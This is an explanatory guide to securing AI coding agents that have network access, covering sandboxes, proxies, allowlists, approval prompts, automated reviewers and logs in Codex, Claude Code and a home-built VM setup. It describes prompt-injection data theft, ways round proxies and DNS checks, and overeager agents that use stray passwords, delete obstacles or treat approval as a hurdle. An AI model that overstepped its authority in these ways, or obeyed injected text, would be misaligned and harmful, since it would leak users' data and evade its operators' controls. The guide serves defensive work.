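# Security practices for AI coding agents with network access: proxies, monitoring and human review

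## What a coding agent can reach and what stands in its way

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs software by calling tools in a loop, with little or no human input between steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. In a typical job described in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a developer types "fix the failing tests", and the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches the project for the responsible code, edits it and runs the tests again.

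A coding agent acts on a computer, whereas earlier coding assistants only suggested text that a person could use or ignore. The agent often has the same files, passwords and network connection as the person who started it, so a mistaken or manipulated agent can leak data or damage systems that its operator never meant it to touch. To reduce this risk, operators restrict what the agent can reach, have people or other models review its actions, and keep records of what it did.

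### The loop of model, harness and tool call

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for an action such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), a file edit or a web request. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

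Because the model never acts on the computer directly, the harness can refuse a call before it runs. According to Anthropic's permission documentation, the harness, not the model, enforces permission rules. Instructions in the prompt influence which commands the model issues, so an instruction not to delete files offers much weaker protection than a rule that blocks the command.

The loop is also vulnerable because whatever a tool returns, such as a web page, a source file or an error message, goes into the same prompt as the user's own words. Codex labels the items in its prompt with roles, and a message from the system's developer carries more weight than one from the user. However, these labels protect the user only to the extent that the model follows them.

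### Why the agent needs the network

Disconnecting the agent from the network would remove a good part of the risk but also much of the agent's usefulness. Most software depends on packages, which are bundles of other people's code that a program called a package manager downloads from a public server called a registry. The agent also looks up documentation on the web, and it fetches and publishes code through hosting services such as GitHub. According to Anthropic's deployment guide, agents often need to log in to databases and internal company services too. The model itself normally requires a network connection. Codex, for example, sends each prompt to a remote server.

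The damage an attacker can do through those connections depends on whose machine the agent runs on. Gumbley and Ryan, in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, point out that developers have always worked with elevated privileges and put components straight into production systems. An attacker who takes over an assistant on a developer's machine could move from there into those systems.

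### Three sources of harm

Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that the agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains that he named it after SQL injection, an older database attack that exploits the same mixing of trusted and untrusted text. Models cannot reliably rank instructions by their source because everything reaches them as one sequence of tokens (word fragments). An attacker only has to leave text where the agent will read it, and needs no access to the victim's computer.

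Even without an attacker, an agent can exceed its authority to finish a task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this overeager behaviour. The agent understands the goal and works towards it, but it uses a password it happened to find or deletes something in its way. Such actions are hard to catch because they look like ordinary problem-solving. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) suggest a cause: OpenAI optimises its main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat a request for approval as another obstacle.

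An agent can also overstep by mistake when it misjudges how far an action reaches, for instance by taking a shared database for a test copy. It would have stayed within its task if it had understood what the action would affect.

A defence against one of these may do nothing about the others. A filter for hostile text will not stop an overeager agent, because there is no hostile text to find. A rule that blocks unknown websites can keep stolen data from reaching an attacker's server, but it will not stop the agent from wiping a database it is authorised to use.

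People in the field also differ on which problem to focus on. Anthropic tuned the automated reviewer in Claude Code to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had found specific examples of both in internal testing. Willison, writing in August 2026, worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage. These positions are compatible, because accidents turn up early in a company's own records, while an attacker can keep rewording a message until one version works.

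Anthropic lists a misaligned model pursuing its own goal as another cause of harmful actions, but said in March 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice. Blocking a harmful action works whatever the cause, if somebody recognises the action as harmful. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intent could make a request that looks harmless.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's post is best known for a rule of thumb about data theft. He calls three capabilities a "lethal trifecta" when one agent has them all:

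- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

An attacker can use a coding agent to steal data this way only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content that can carry the attacker's instructions, and has a way to send the data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft.

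A typical coding agent has all three. Software Mansion's *Security*, a guide for developers, argues that the first, access to private data, is usually impossible to remove because the agent is there to work on a private codebase or a personal machine. Untrusted content arrives with every search result and every outside tool's description. The network access that the work requires also gives the agent a way to send data out. Willison notes that any tool able to make a web request can pass information to an attacker, even if it only loads an image.

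Willison also lists more than a dozen AI products in which researchers had demonstrated this attack, and says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outward channel. This is a fairly strong argument for concentrating on the network. Such fixes help less when users combine tools from several suppliers, because no single vendor can then close the gap. Willison has little faith in products marketed as able to detect injected text, because a filter that catches 95% of attacks would still fail by the standards of web security.

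The trifecta covers data theft but not destruction. An agent with no outward channel can still delete files it can access, and it can do so by mistake, without any attacker involved. Software Mansion widens the third item from an outward channel to any meaningful side effect, which makes the rule more complete but much harder to satisfy.

### Controls that prevent, detect or limit damage

Lecture slides from UT Austin reduce every permission system to two questions: what the agent can touch and when it must ask permission. OpenAI's documentation divides the controls in Codex the same way. Operators also need a way to find out afterwards what happened. The table lists the main controls and what each mostly contributes.

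| Control | Definition | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Giving a program only the access its current task needs | Limits damage |
| Sandbox | An isolated environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses the agent can reach | Prevents some actions and limits the damage from others |
| Proxy | A server that makes network requests on the agent's behalf and can allow, refuse, alter or record them | Prevents connections and supplies records |
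| Allowlist | A list of permitted destinations or commands; the system refuses anything else or sends it for approval | Prevents |
| Approval prompt | A request that a person allow or refuse a tool call before it runs | Prevents |
| Automated reviewer | A second model that allows or blocks a tool call before it runs | Prevents |
| Monitor | A model or rule set that reads an agent's record, usually after the actions, and raises alerts | Detects |

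An operator can rely more on detection when the action can be undone. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a developer who notices a bad edit an hour later can restore the file. Anthropic states that no such copy exists for actions on remote databases, online services or live deployments. Leaked data cannot be recalled either, although a quick alert may still give the operator time to cancel a stolen password. Limiting damage is the fallback when other controls fail, but it cannot protect everything. Anthropic warns that any setup that lets programs inside the sandbox connect to outside systems can still leak whatever the agent can read.

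### One package installation, layer by layer

Suppose the tests fail because the project lacks a library. The model requests a shell command that uses npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, to download and install it. The steps below follow Claude Code with its sandbox switched on (the sandbox is off by default).

The harness first compares the command with its permission rules. It checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. If the developer has saved a rule that allows npm installations, the harness normally lets the command proceed without asking the developer. The rule matches the text of the command, which includes the package's name but nothing about its code. Anthropic's documentation cautions that such a rule matches the way the agent usually writes a command and is not a security boundary around the program.

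If no rule settles the matter, a person or the automated reviewer decides. A person gets an approval prompt showing the command and a short description, and can look the package up before answering. The reviewer, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to approve a command, and tool results because hostile text usually arrives in them. As a result, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found a package name in the project's own notes or on a malicious web page. By default, the reviewer also allows any package already listed in the project's manifest, the file that declares its dependencies.

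The command then starts inside the sandbox, where the operating system applies the limits to it and to every process it starts. According to Anthropic's sandbox documentation, these limits hold even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests. By default, the installation can write to the project directory and a temporary folder. It can read almost the entire disk, including files that hold passwords, unless the operator blocks access to them. The operating system checks file paths and connections but cannot judge purpose, so inside the project directory it mostly treats a harmful file like any other.

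This sandbox also covers only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in file tools run outside it, as do local tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to other services. Bolin reports the same limit for MCP tools in Codex. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, the file tools and the shell can access the same files, and a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

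To reach the registry, the command has to go through the proxy, because the sandbox gives it no direct route to the internet. The proxy compares the registry's hostname with the allowlist. If the name is missing, the connection waits for a decision or fails, depending on the settings. By default, the proxy does not decrypt the traffic it allows, so the operator can learn that the command contacted the registry, but not which package it requested or what else it sent. According to the deployment guide, the agent can therefore send data to any domain on the list. The proxy also takes the hostname from the program that makes the request, which weakens the check. Operators who need stronger checks can run a proxy that decrypts, inspects and re-encrypts the traffic, but they then have to manage the security certificates this requires.

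The registry receives a package name and version and returns the files. It has no information about the developer's task, so it cannot distinguish a sensible choice from one an attacker suggested. Package servers also have flaws of their own, and in the case of OpenAI and Hugging Face, agents broke through a shared server.

Some packages come with install scripts, small programs that npm used to run automatically after the download. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced in June that npm would stop running them unless the project explicitly allows it, and GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) confirmed the new default in July. The same release stops npm from fetching dependencies from git repositories or arbitrary web addresses without permission. Unreviewed install scripts therefore no longer run with the agent's access by default,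 but the rest of the package's code still runs as soon as the tests use it, within whatever limits the sandbox sets.

The last layer is the log. The harness can record the user's request, the tool call, the approval decision and the result, and the proxy can record that it allowed the connection. OpenAI (2026), describing its internal use of Codex, says that ordinary security logs mostly show what happened, such as a process starting or a file changing, while the agent's own logs help explain why. Neither kind of log shows the contents of traffic that no layer decrypted. A log can't stop an action by itself, so its value depends on who reads it and how soon. When security software at OpenAI flags something unusual that Codex did, a separate AI system analyzes the agent's logs and passes its findings to the security team, which decides whether the agent behaved as expected, made a harmless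 mistake or did something that needs a response.

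## OpenAI Codex: network access off by default, then opened site by site

OpenAI ships Codex with network access off by default, which closes the outward channel of the lethal trifecta. Operators then allow access to the sites their work needs. The cloud and local versions of Codex have separate network controls. The cloud version runs in a container, an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers. The local version runs on the developer's own computer as a desktop app, a command-line program or a code editor extension.

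### The cloud version's two phases

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a Codex cloud task starts with a set-up phase, in which scripts with full internet access download and install the packages the project needs. The agent phase then runs offline unless the operator has enabled internet access for that environment. The set-up scripts can use passwords and keys that the operator has stored as secrets, but Codex removes these before the agent phase starts.

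This order protects the secrets from prompt injection. By the time the agent reads a hostile web page or bug report, the secrets have been removed and, by default, internet access is off. The set-up phase has less protection. A malicious package that runs code during installation can access both the secrets and the internet, and the agent's allowlist doesn't apply yet. Operators should pin package versions and supply only the secrets that set-up needs.

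Some tasks need the network later, for instance when the agent has to add a library halfway through. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a switch for each environment and three presets for the allowlist:

- "None" is an empty list, to which the operator adds domains.
- "Common dependencies" contains 71 domains that developers often use to download and build software. The operator can add more.
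- "All" permits every domain.

OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问*, a Chinese-language edition of the page from September 2026, keeps these defaults and presets and suggests starting from a preset that works, then narrowing it. When internet access for Codex was new in June 2025, Willison called it sensible to have access off by default with an optional allowlist.

The "Common dependencies" preset, however, covers more than package registries such as npmjs.org and pypi.org. It also includes google.com, microsoft.com and several code-hosting sites, among them github.com and gitlab.com. Anyone can publish on GitHub, so allowing the whole domain gives the agent access to strangers' projects as well as the company's own. The preset blocks an attacker's own server but not sites where an attacker can post text for the agent to read. A project written in one programming language needs only a handful of the preset's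 71 domains, so its operator would do better to start from "None" and add those.

### Why the request method matters

Operators of the cloud version can also restrict the agent's web requests by method, the part of a request that specifies what the server should do. GET retrieves a page or file, HEAD retrieves only a description of it, and OPTIONS retrieves a list of the methods the server accepts. By convention, none of these changes anything on the server. If the operator permits only these three, Codex blocks the rest, including POST and PUT, which send data to the server, and DELETE, which removes data from it.

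The method limit stops the agent from uploading a file, publishing a package or posting a public comment through an ordinary web request, even on a site that the allowlist permits. OpenAI illustrates the risk of internet access with a bug report whose hidden instructions lead Codex to upload part of the project's history to a stranger's server. Either the method limit or an allowlist that omits the server would block that upload. The method limit disrupts fairly little because most downloads use GET, although some tools, including the version-control program git, use POST even to fetch files.

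A read-only request can still leak data. The client can put almost any short text, such as a password, in the address it requests, and the server receives that text whether or not it returns a page. Some services also break convention by making changes in response to GET requests. Allowing only read-only methods makes large leaks harder, but a short allowlist of sites matters more because it limits who can receive leaked data.

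### The local version's two switches

In its default mode on a developer's computer, Codex can edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking, but needs approval for a command that uses the network. Developers who want to open the network more permanently have two settings, both off by default. One gives the agent's commands network access, and the other sends their traffic through a proxy that applies the operator's rules.

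| Network access | Proxy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off or on | Commands have no network access |
| On | Off | Commands can connect directly to any destination |
| On | On | Commands can reach only the destinations that the rules permit |

A developer who doesn't know about the proxy can easily turn on network access to fix one failed download, which gives every later command an unrestricted connection.

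When the proxy is on and has no rules, Codex blocks every outside destination. The operator then adds rules to allow or deny domains, and a deny rule always overrides an allow rule. A rule for an exact name matches only that name. A rule for `*.example.com` matches subdomains such as `api.example.com` but not `example.com` itself, while `**.example.com` matches both. Allowing `*` alone permits every public site that isn't denied, and OpenAI advises treating it as broad network access. Wildcards are especially risky with hosting companies, which often give each customer a subdomain, because one rule can admit thousands of unrelated sites.

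OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer way to organise these rules, which was still in beta in July 2026. A permission profile is a named set of file and network rules for one kind of work, so a developer can keep one profile with no network access for editing and another that allows access to a registry. Profiles do not combine with the older sandbox settings. If an older setting remains in any configuration file that Codex loads, Codex normally uses it and ignores the profile, so a developer could write network rules that never take effect.

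Like the sandbox, the domain rules do not cover MCP servers. Browser tools, connectors to other applications and web search also have their own controls. By default, web search returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, so Codex can look up documentation with the network off and is less likely to read a page that an attacker has just written. OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

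### Private addresses and name lookups

A developer's computer can usually reach systems that the public internet cannot, such as a test database on the same machine or an administration page on the office network. Many of these systems require little proof of identity because their owners assume that anyone who can connect should have access. The Codex proxy therefore blocks local and private addresses by default. An operator can make an exception with a rule for an exact numerical address or for `localhost`, the name a computer uses for itself. Wildcard rules do not create exceptions, and a permitted name stays blocked if it leads to a private address.

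To enforce this, Codex's proxy looks up the destination's name before it permits a connection. The lookup uses the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name such as `example.com` into a numerical address. The proxy refuses the connection if the lookup fails, takes too long or returns an address that is not public.

OpenAI calls this check "best-effort" because a domain's owner can change its DNS records after the check, so the connection may use a different address from the one the proxy checked. This problem is known as DNS rebinding. Preventing it completely would require each connection to use the address that passed the check. OpenAI advises operators who expect hostile DNS to add controls at a lower layer, such as a firewall that checks the IP address each connection actually uses.

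This gap matters more when the allowlist is broad, because rebinding requires control over the DNS answers for a permitted name. Few attackers will have that control if the list contains only two exact names that belong to well-run organisations, but anyone who registers a domain has it if the list contains `*`.

### The settings that OpenAI labels dangerous

OpenAI puts a warning into the names of several settings that remove a boundary. Two of them affect the proxy:

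- `dangerously_allow_non_loopback_proxy` can let other machines connect to the proxy, which normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on.
- `dangerously_allow_all_unix_sockets` removes the allowlist for Unix sockets, the channels through which programs on one computer talk to each other. A command in the sandbox could then reach any local service that listens on one, including services with more authority than the command has.

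The sandbox mode `danger-full-access` removes the sandbox, and the option `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. OpenAI accepts their use inside a container that provides its own isolation, but only for trusted projects, because a malicious project could still send out everything in the container, including Codex's own credentials.

The setting `allow_local_binding` turns off the guard on private addresses, although its name gives no warning of this. A sample policy in OpenAI's *Managed configuration* turns on both `allow_local_binding` and `dangerously_allow_all_unix_sockets`, so an administrator who copied it unchanged would open two boundaries that the security guide recommends keeping closed. OpenAI also turns on `allow_local_binding` for its own staff so that Codex can reach programs on their machines, although a rule for `localhost`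 would be narrower.

### How an administrator keeps developers from loosening the rules

Developers can normally remove a network rule by editing a configuration file. Companies can prevent this with settings that OpenAI calls requirements, which users cannot override. If a developer's setting conflicts with a requirement, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the developer. OpenAI also offers managed defaults, which only set the starting values. Developers can change them during a session, and Codex restores them at the next launch, so companies need to use requirements for any network limit they want to enforce.

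An administrator can list permitted and forbidden domains. Developers can't unblock a forbidden domain, because deny rules override allow rules. They can by default add their own domains to the permitted list, according to a change note by the Codex developer viyatb-oai. If the administrator turns on `managed_allowed_domains_only`, Codex accepts only the domains on the company's list and refuses all others without asking the developer. The administrator must also supply that list, since otherwise no domains are permitted.

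Other routes to the network need separate rules. Through the same requirements, an administrator can forbid full-access mode and running without approval prompts, restrict web search to OpenAI's index, specify which MCP servers Codex may use, and disable its browser tools. The agent might also try to edit the configuration. By default, the sandbox makes the project's `.codex` folder read-only, which prevents commands from rewriting the settings there.

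Enforcement has some gaps. If a developer belongs to several groups with different policies, Codex applies only the first matching policy. A strict network rule in the second would have no effect, even if the first policy has none. Companies can also distribute requirements through OpenAI's cloud service, but according to the documentation from June 2026, Codex continues without them if it has no valid saved copy and cannot fetch a new one. Versions of the program may differ on this point, so administrators should test it. Codex also reads requirements from a system file on each machine, which does not depend on a download.

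Logging has a similar weakness. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* notes that companies turn on log export for local Codex through the managed defaults, which developers can change during a session. The security vendor's workaround is to use the requirements to configure a hook, a script that Codex runs at set moments.

### A worked decision: one registry and one internal service

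A company's developers might use local Codex on a JavaScript project where the agent needs npm's package registry and an internal service that supplies test data from a private address on the company network. The administrator should first ask whether both connections have to be open while the agent works. If the list of packages rarely changes, a developer can install them beforehand, much as the cloud version does in its set-up phase, and the agent then needs access only to the internal service.

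If the agent does need both, a reasonable policy would look like this:

| Item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Package registry | Allow its exact hostname | A wildcard would admit subdomains that the project doesn't use |
| Internal service | Allow this one service and no other private address | Other internal systems may trust any connection from inside |
| Company log server | Allow if Codex exports its logs there | Codex cannot deliver logs to a server it cannot reach |
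| File-sharing and text-sharing sites | Deny by name | The denial holds even if somebody later widens the allowlist |
| All other domains | Refuse without asking | The administrator already knows what the project needs |
| Full-access mode, Unix sockets, unlisted MCP servers | Refuse | Each could bypass the domain rules or reach a more powerful program |

The internal service is the hardest entry to add, because its hostname resolves to a private address, which the proxy blocks even when the hostname is on the allowlist. The administrator can allow the exact IP address, which keeps the block in place for all other private addresses. Commands then have to use the IP address instead of the hostname, and this can fail if the service encrypts its traffic with a certificate issued only for the hostname. Alternatively, the administrator can allow the hostname and turn on `allow_local_binding`,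 which OpenAI recommends only where a permitted hostname has to resolve to a private address. This removes the block for every hostname on the allowlist. The risk is tolerable if the list contains only a few exact hostnames and is backed by a firewall, but combining the setting with a `*` rule would expose much of the internal network.

Credentials limit what the agent can do at the destinations it can reach. The local proxy settings in OpenAI's guides restrict destinations but not request methods, so the internal service should enforce read-only access. The company can give the agent an account that can read test data but not change anything, and keep any password for publishing packages off the machine.

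The remaining risk comes largely from allowing the internal service and the registry together. The service supplies private data, while the registry supplies text and code written by strangers and also receives requests from the agent, so these two approved destinations are enough to complete the lethal trifecta. Separate permission profiles would help, with one for installing packages without access to the service and another for using the service without a route to the outside. A malicious package installed under the first profile could still run under the second and misuse the service, but it couldn't send the data out directly. The developer would also have to delete any test data left in the project folder before opening the registry again.

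Network settings cannot distinguish safe packages from unsafe ones. According to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, AI tools often suggest packages that do not exist, and attackers register the invented names. OWASP recommends checking a package's age, download count and maintainers before installing it, or keeping a company list of approved packages. For this project, an approved list would reduce the remaining risk more than any further change to the proxy.

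### How the design compares with published guidance

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives the most specific advice on agents' network access. Written by the chip company's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, it treats network controls as mandatory. Programs in the sandbox should need a person's approval to open any connection, except to destinations on a tight allowlist. A company denylist should apply to every user.

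Codex can meet most of this, although its 71-domain preset is hard to call narrow. By default, it requires approval for network access. Its exact-name rules allow a narrow list of domains, and any domain an administrator denies stays blocked even if a developer adds it to the list.

NVIDIA also recommends limiting name lookups to trusted DNS servers, because a lookup can carry data out. The Codex check instead keeps permitted names from leading to private addresses. OpenAI's guides describe no proxy setting for choosing the DNS server, so a company has to restrict lookups elsewhere in its network.

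OWASP advises operators to block outbound access for tasks that don't need it and to give the agent short-lived credentials that work only for the task at hand. Codex's default follows the first recommendation. OWASP adds that many developers run agents with automatic approval and the developer's own full permissions. This habit would cancel much of the benefit of a careful default.

Government guidance is stricter. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work. Read literally, that would exclude many private codebases, including some on which companies already use Codex. The agencies also warn about outdated allowlists and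 stale permissions, where a system checks access once at the start and never again. In one of their scenarios, an attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to a company's customer-support agent. Because the agent keeps relying on old authorisations, the attacker can use it to manage customers' accounts and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Network rules cannot address every concern in the guidance. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. An allowlist would not have helped, because the user wanted the agent to use the booking system. The joint guidance also recommends human approval of high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined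 in joint cyber agency guidance*, and this could have prevented the incident.

NVIDIA recommends requiring a new approval each time an agent tries to cross a boundary, because an attacker can exploit an approval that the system remembers. But it also warns that people who see too many prompts start to approve them without reading. OpenAI, by contrast, lets its own staff approve a type of action for a whole session, and an automated reviewer handles many of the requests that would otherwise interrupt them.

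The two aims conflict less when few connections need a decision. NVIDIA recommends allowlists partly for this reason, and wants manual approval to remain a rarely used fallback. With the exclusive company allowlist, Codex refuses unlisted domains without a prompt, and a developer who needs another domain has to ask the administrator. This suits a project with settled needs but would be tiresome in exploratory work, where the agent keeps needing new sites. Prompts make more sense there, provided somebody regularly reads the proxy's record of allowed and refused connections, adds routine destinations to the allowlist and removes those the project no longer uses.

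## Making the proxy the only way out: Claude Code's deployment guide and a self-built example

An allowlist restricts only traffic that passes through the proxy enforcing it, so a program that can connect directly to the internet can bypass the list. Codex's managed proxy works with a sandbox, but operators who assemble their own protection have to block direct connections themselves.

### Advisory and enforced proxying

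Developers usually direct programs to a proxy by putting its address in environment variables, mainly `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY`, which programs can read when they start. This arrangement is only advisory, because each program has to read the variables and follow them. According to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, most common tools do, including git and the package managers npm and pip. Some programs connect directly instead. For example, the built-in web-request function in Node.js, which is widely used to run JavaScript outside a browser, ignores the variables by default. An agent can therefore bypass the proxy by accident when it runs an ordinary script.

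Some commercial products work this way by default. Blaxel, which hosts sandboxes for agents, warns that unless the customer turns on enforcement, its domain filter does not cover tools that ignore the proxy variables.

Enforced proxying means the program can reach the network only through the proxy. One way to do this is to isolate the sandbox from the network, leaving only a channel to the proxy. Claude Code's own sandbox does this on Linux, and on a Mac the operating system blocks nearly every connection except the one to the proxy. Another way is to use a firewall, a set of rules in the operating system that drops or redirects traffic. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a firewall for agents that run in GitHub Actions, the company's service for automated jobs. It redirects web traffic to a proxy regardless of the program's settings and drops almost all other traffic.

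If the proxy settings are only advisory, a program that ignores them connects directly, and the proxy neither filters nor records the connection. On an isolated network, the same program fails to connect, even if its destination is on the allowlist. Anthropic lists most database drivers and plain SSH, a tool for logging in to other computers, among the programs that fail this way.

Such failures are safe, but they give developers a reason to make exceptions. Claude Code's documentation suggests running an incompatible tool outside the sandbox, where it has the developer's full access and no network limits. The agent may also ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. If the developer has saved a rule that allows the command, the retry runs without a prompt. Administrators can turn these retries off.

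A proxy that handles more kinds of traffic reduces the need for exceptions. Docker's *Local policy* describes sandboxes that send all outbound TCP traffic, including web requests, SSH and most database connections, through a proxy on the developer's machine. The developer can then allow a single SSH server by name and port.

### INNOQ's virtual machine, proxy and firewall

INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network*, published in March 2026, shows what enforcement takes on an ordinary Mac. Its author, a developer at the software consultancy INNOQ, is not a network specialist and asked the company's security experts to check the design. It has four parts:

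| Part | What it does | What would fail without it |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer inside the Mac | Keeps the agent away from the Mac's other files and passwords | The agent could read whatever the developer can read |
| Squid, a widely used proxy program, running on the Mac | Checks each requested site against an allowlist and logs the result | The developer would have to approve numerical addresses without knowing which sites they belong to |
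| Proxy settings inside the VM | Direct ordinary tools to Squid | The firewall would block those tools, and most work would stop |
| Firewall rules inside the VM | Drop traffic that does not go to Squid, with a few exceptions | Any program that ignored the settings could reach the whole internet |

In INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. You should too* (2025), the developer first set up the VM, which holds only files that the agent may see and delete. Its credentials are a read-only token for the company's private package repository and the keys that the agents need to contact their models. An early version also held a key for the company's code server. At a colleague's suggestion, the developer now keeps all communication with that server on the Mac and shares only the downloaded code with the VM, so the agent cannot publish changes in the developer's name.

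At that stage the VM still had an open internet connection, and the developer approved the agents' requests one by one. According to the write-up, this had become a habit of selecting "yes".

Squid replaced those decisions with an allowlist. To open an encrypted connection, a program first sends the proxy a request naming the site, and Squid opens the connection only if that name is on the list. It accepts only requests for encrypted web connections on the standard port. Squid's settings and logs are on the Mac, outside the VM, so the agent cannot edit them.

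Gradle, a tool for building Java programs, needed its own proxy configuration. The firewall then made the proxy settings compulsory by dropping all outgoing traffic except connections within the VM, replies on open connections, name lookups, and traffic to local test databases and the port where Squid listens. The developer tested this by switching off the proxy settings and confirming that sites outside the allowlist were unreachable.

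The allowlist has 12 entries and rarely changes. The agents don't search the web. When a question needs current information, the developer asks a browser chatbot that has no access to the code. This splits up the lethal trifecta, because the agent with private files can reach very few sites and the chatbot that can search the web has little to leak. With these limits in place, the developer runs both Codex and Claude Code without approval prompts. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* limits this practice to containers, VMs and Anthropic's sandbox runtime.

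### Where the home-made version is weaker

The firewall rules disappeared when the VM restarted. Saving them permanently caused a conflict with Docker, the container software that the developer's tests use, because Docker has to add its own firewall rules first. The developer wrote a small service that loads the rules after Docker starts and shows a flashing warning in the command prompt if loading fails.

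The warning matters because the VM has an open connection whenever the rules fail to load, which engineers call failing open. A colleague proposed cutting off the network in that case, but trying this made the machine unusable because the developer's only way into the VM also used the network. If the rules failed to load at night, an unattended agent would keep working with nobody there to see the warning.

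GitHub's firewall fails closed in nearly every case. If the proxy crashes, traffic stops. If the redirect rules inside the agent's container do not load, another set of rules on the host (the machine that runs the container) drops the traffic. The exception is an attacker with administrator rights on the host, who could remove those rules. GitHub accepts this risk because such an attacker could already read every secret on the machine, and because each job starts on a fresh machine.

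GitHub's rules are also harder for the agent to change, because its container drops the privilege needed to alter the firewall before the agent starts. INNOQ's firewall runs in the same VM as the agent, so it relies on the agent's account having no administrator rights there. The write-up says only the administrator should be able to modify the rules. Anyone copying the design should also check the agent's access to Docker, since control of Docker usually gives control of the machine.

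Containers also need their own firewall rules. INNOQ's published rules filter traffic from the VM's own programs, but Linux applies a different set of rules to container traffic. GitHub's host rules cover any container the agent starts.

The INNOQ developer's firewall lets the VM send name lookups to any DNS server, a gap the developer plans to narrow. GitHub permits only chosen servers, as NVIDIA recommends. This helps, but a trusted server still forwards each query, including any data hidden in it, to whoever runs the domain. It is safer to have no DNS inside the sandbox and let the proxy look up names, as Anthropic's guide does for containers.

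### What each kind of isolation protects against

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates the chance that an agent does something harmful from the damage it could then do. Training and safeguards have lowered the chance, it argues, while the possible damage grows as agents gain more access. Isolation mainly reduces the damage. The deployment guide compares four options:

| Option | Main protection | Cost |
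|---|---|---|
| Sandbox runtime | The operating system stops the agent from using files and sites outside its limits | Very little slowdown, simple to set up |
| Container | The agent gets its own view of files, processes and network | Little slowdown, but the strength depends on the configuration |
| gVisor | Software between a container and the host handles most requests to the operating system, so malicious code has less to attack | Medium to high slowdown |
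| Virtual machine | The agent gets its own operating system, so a flaw there does not directly expose the host | High slowdown, and more to manage |

Anthropic publishes the sandbox runtime as a separate package. It uses the same technology as Claude Code's built-in sandbox but can enclose the entire program, including the file tools and MCP servers that the built-in version leaves out. Anthropic still labels it a research preview. According to the guide, it offers many individual developers a large improvement for little effort.

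A container can be nearly as open as the host or very restrictive. Anthropic's hardened example runs under an ordinary user account and lets the agent read the project but not change it. The container has no network connection, so the agent's only way out is a single channel to a proxy outside the container. An agent that has to edit code would also need a writable folder.

The slowdown from gVisor depends on the workload. Pure calculation runs at about normal speed, simple requests to the operating system take about twice as long, and programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. Installing packages and building software involve many small files, so a team should time its own builds before choosing gVisor.

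Virtual machines (VMs) can be lightweight. Firecracker, a program for running very small ones, can start a VM in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Anthropic cautions that a VM is not automatically safer than gVisor, because a VM's security depends on the software that simulates its hardware.

### Three limits that the guide states

One of the three weaknesses Anthropic lists for the sandbox runtime is that programs inside it use the same kernel as the host, as they do in an ordinary container. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files and devices, so a flaw in it could let malicious code escape. The remedy is gVisor or a VM. An operator who runs an agent on a trusted project may reasonably accept the risk, but a company that runs many customers' agents on one machine has much more to lose.

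Stronger isolation does nothing about the other two weaknesses, which affect any proxy that checks only site names.

Because the request is encrypted, such a proxy cannot confirm that it is meant for the site the program named. Malicious code in the sandbox may therefore be able to reach a destination not on the list. Ordinary mistakes rarely lead to this, because a non-malicious program gives the true name.

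An allowed site can also receive stolen data. Anthropic warns operators to be careful when the agent holds broad credentials for a site, since it could use them to send data out or to make the site contact other systems. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, had a version of this problem. According to InfoQ (2026), an outside researcher reported that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The upload went through Anthropic's file-storage service, at an address the allowlist had to include because the agent contacts its model there.

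INNOQ's allowlist needs the model providers' addresses for the same reason, so a short list does not solve the problem. Each entry permits everything the site can do, including storing files for strangers. Operators should check whether someone outside the company could have an account on each listed site, as they could with package registries, code hosts and model providers. A listed site may also be broken into, as in the case of OpenAI and Hugging Face.

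### Decrypting the traffic

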